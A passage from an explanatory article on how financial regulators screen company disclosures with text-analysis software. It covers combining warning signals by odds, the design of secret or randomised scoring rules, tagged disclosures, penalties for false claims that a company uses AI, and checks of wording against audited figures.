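| Negative words per 100 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Very little, since editing alone could explain it |
| Tone of the press release and the call | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.3 and −0.2 | Executives sounded less confident on the call, so it is worth checking whether they sold shares |
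| Questions left unanswered | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Four concerned late payments, so ask about those |
| Similarity of the risk section to the previous one | 0.95 | 0.70 | A new sentence says that a bank may not renew the company's credit line |
| Claims that AI approves loans | None | Three | The company has no AI staff or known supplier, so ask for the system's records |
| Loans at least 60 days late | 3 percent | 5 percent | More borrowers are struggling, whatever the text says |

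If companies normally leave 11 percent of questions unanswered, and each question is independent of the others, a company has about a 2 percent chance of leaving six or more out of 20 unanswered. A regulator that screened 4,000 companies would therefore expect about 70 to reach six by chance, and would need other evidence before acting.

Combining signals helps. Suppose 2 in 100 such lenders are hiding serious trouble, so the odds are 2 to 98. Suppose also that this many non-answers is three times as common among them as among other lenders, and a new warning about funding four times as common. The odds become

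$$\frac{2}{98} \times 3 \times 4 = \frac{24}{98},$$

or a probability of about 20 percent. If the rise in late loans is five times as common among troubled lenders, the probability goes up to 55 percent. The cheerful tone doesn't change it, because troubled and healthy lenders can edit their reports equally well.

The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent once the supervisor knows whether a lender is in trouble, but they may not be. Confidential merger talks, for example, could explain both the refusals and the new risk section. A probability of 55 percent therefore justifies a request for loan records and the terms of the credit line, but not a penalty. A bank supervisor can often demand these records privately, whereas an ordinary investor has to wait for the next filing.

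### How regulators screen text

Supervisors already use software to choose what to read. By 2024 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had a program called Athena that helps its staff search and compare supervisory documents and news. China's securities regulator made AI-related disclosure violations an enforcement priority for 2024 and 2025. According to Wen and Guo, the regulator had recognised that there were too many to inspect manually.

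Wen and Guo tested their program with 14 regulatory analysts. The analysts reviewed cases 43 percent faster and detected 28 percent more of the real violations when they used its reports, which set out the evidence for and against each claim. The trial was small, and it does not show how the analysts would do once companies started writing with the program in mind. But the design suits the task, because analysts can check the program's findings against the patent record or the job advertisement and disagree with them.

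### What regulators could change

Regulators could keep their scoring rules private, since disclosure made scores less accurate in the Kenyan experiment. They could also prepare several rules and draw one by lot each year. If tuning a report to one rule would bring a benefit $B$ and cost $c$, and there are $n$ equally likely rules, a company gains only when

$$\frac{B}{n} > c.$$

With ten rules, the benefit would have to be more than ten times the cost. But edits that improve the score under every rule would still be worthwhile, so the rules would have to differ in substance, and a new list of negative words each year would not be enough.

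Companies can't easily contest secret rules. A lender whose new law firm rewrote its risk section might be flagged every year without learning why. Regulators might not notice such errors either if they examined only the companies that the program selected. They could answer much of this objection by using the score only to decide whom to examine, and by showing the company the passages and evidence before any penalty. Examining some companies at random would reveal how often the program misses trouble. Choosing rules at random is unfair in another way, because two companies with the same text could be treated differently in different years.

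Regulators could also require companies to tag facts outside the accounts, so that software can find them however the surrounding prose is worded. A company that claims to use AI might have to tag the system's purpose, the date it came into use and the amount spent on it. An investigator could then check each of these facts instead of a general claim. But companies would have to agree on what counts as AI, and some would relabel ordinary software to fit the definition. Tagging also costs small companies more relative to their size.

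Regulators can also penalise misleading statements more heavily to discourage exaggeration. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Such cases are easier to prove when the claim is specific. It would be much harder to punish a company for calling demand "resilient", so penalties could push writers from checkable lies toward vague optimism. Stronger penalties might also make more companies avoid questions about future performance, as companies about to raise money already do. But the threat of lawsuits is probably one reason that changes to risk sections have been so informative.

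Finally, regulators can check text against audited data. If a company reports resilient demand while its sales volumes fall, software can flag the mismatch for an examiner. The company could evade this check only by falsifying its accounts, which is a more serious offence than using optimistic wording and harder to get past an auditor. But annual audited figures arrive months after many of the events they describe, and they don't cover everything executives talk about, such as whether a program really approves loans. Bank supervisors are better placed than securities regulators because they can collect confidential loan data during the year, though the public can't repeat checks that rely on it.
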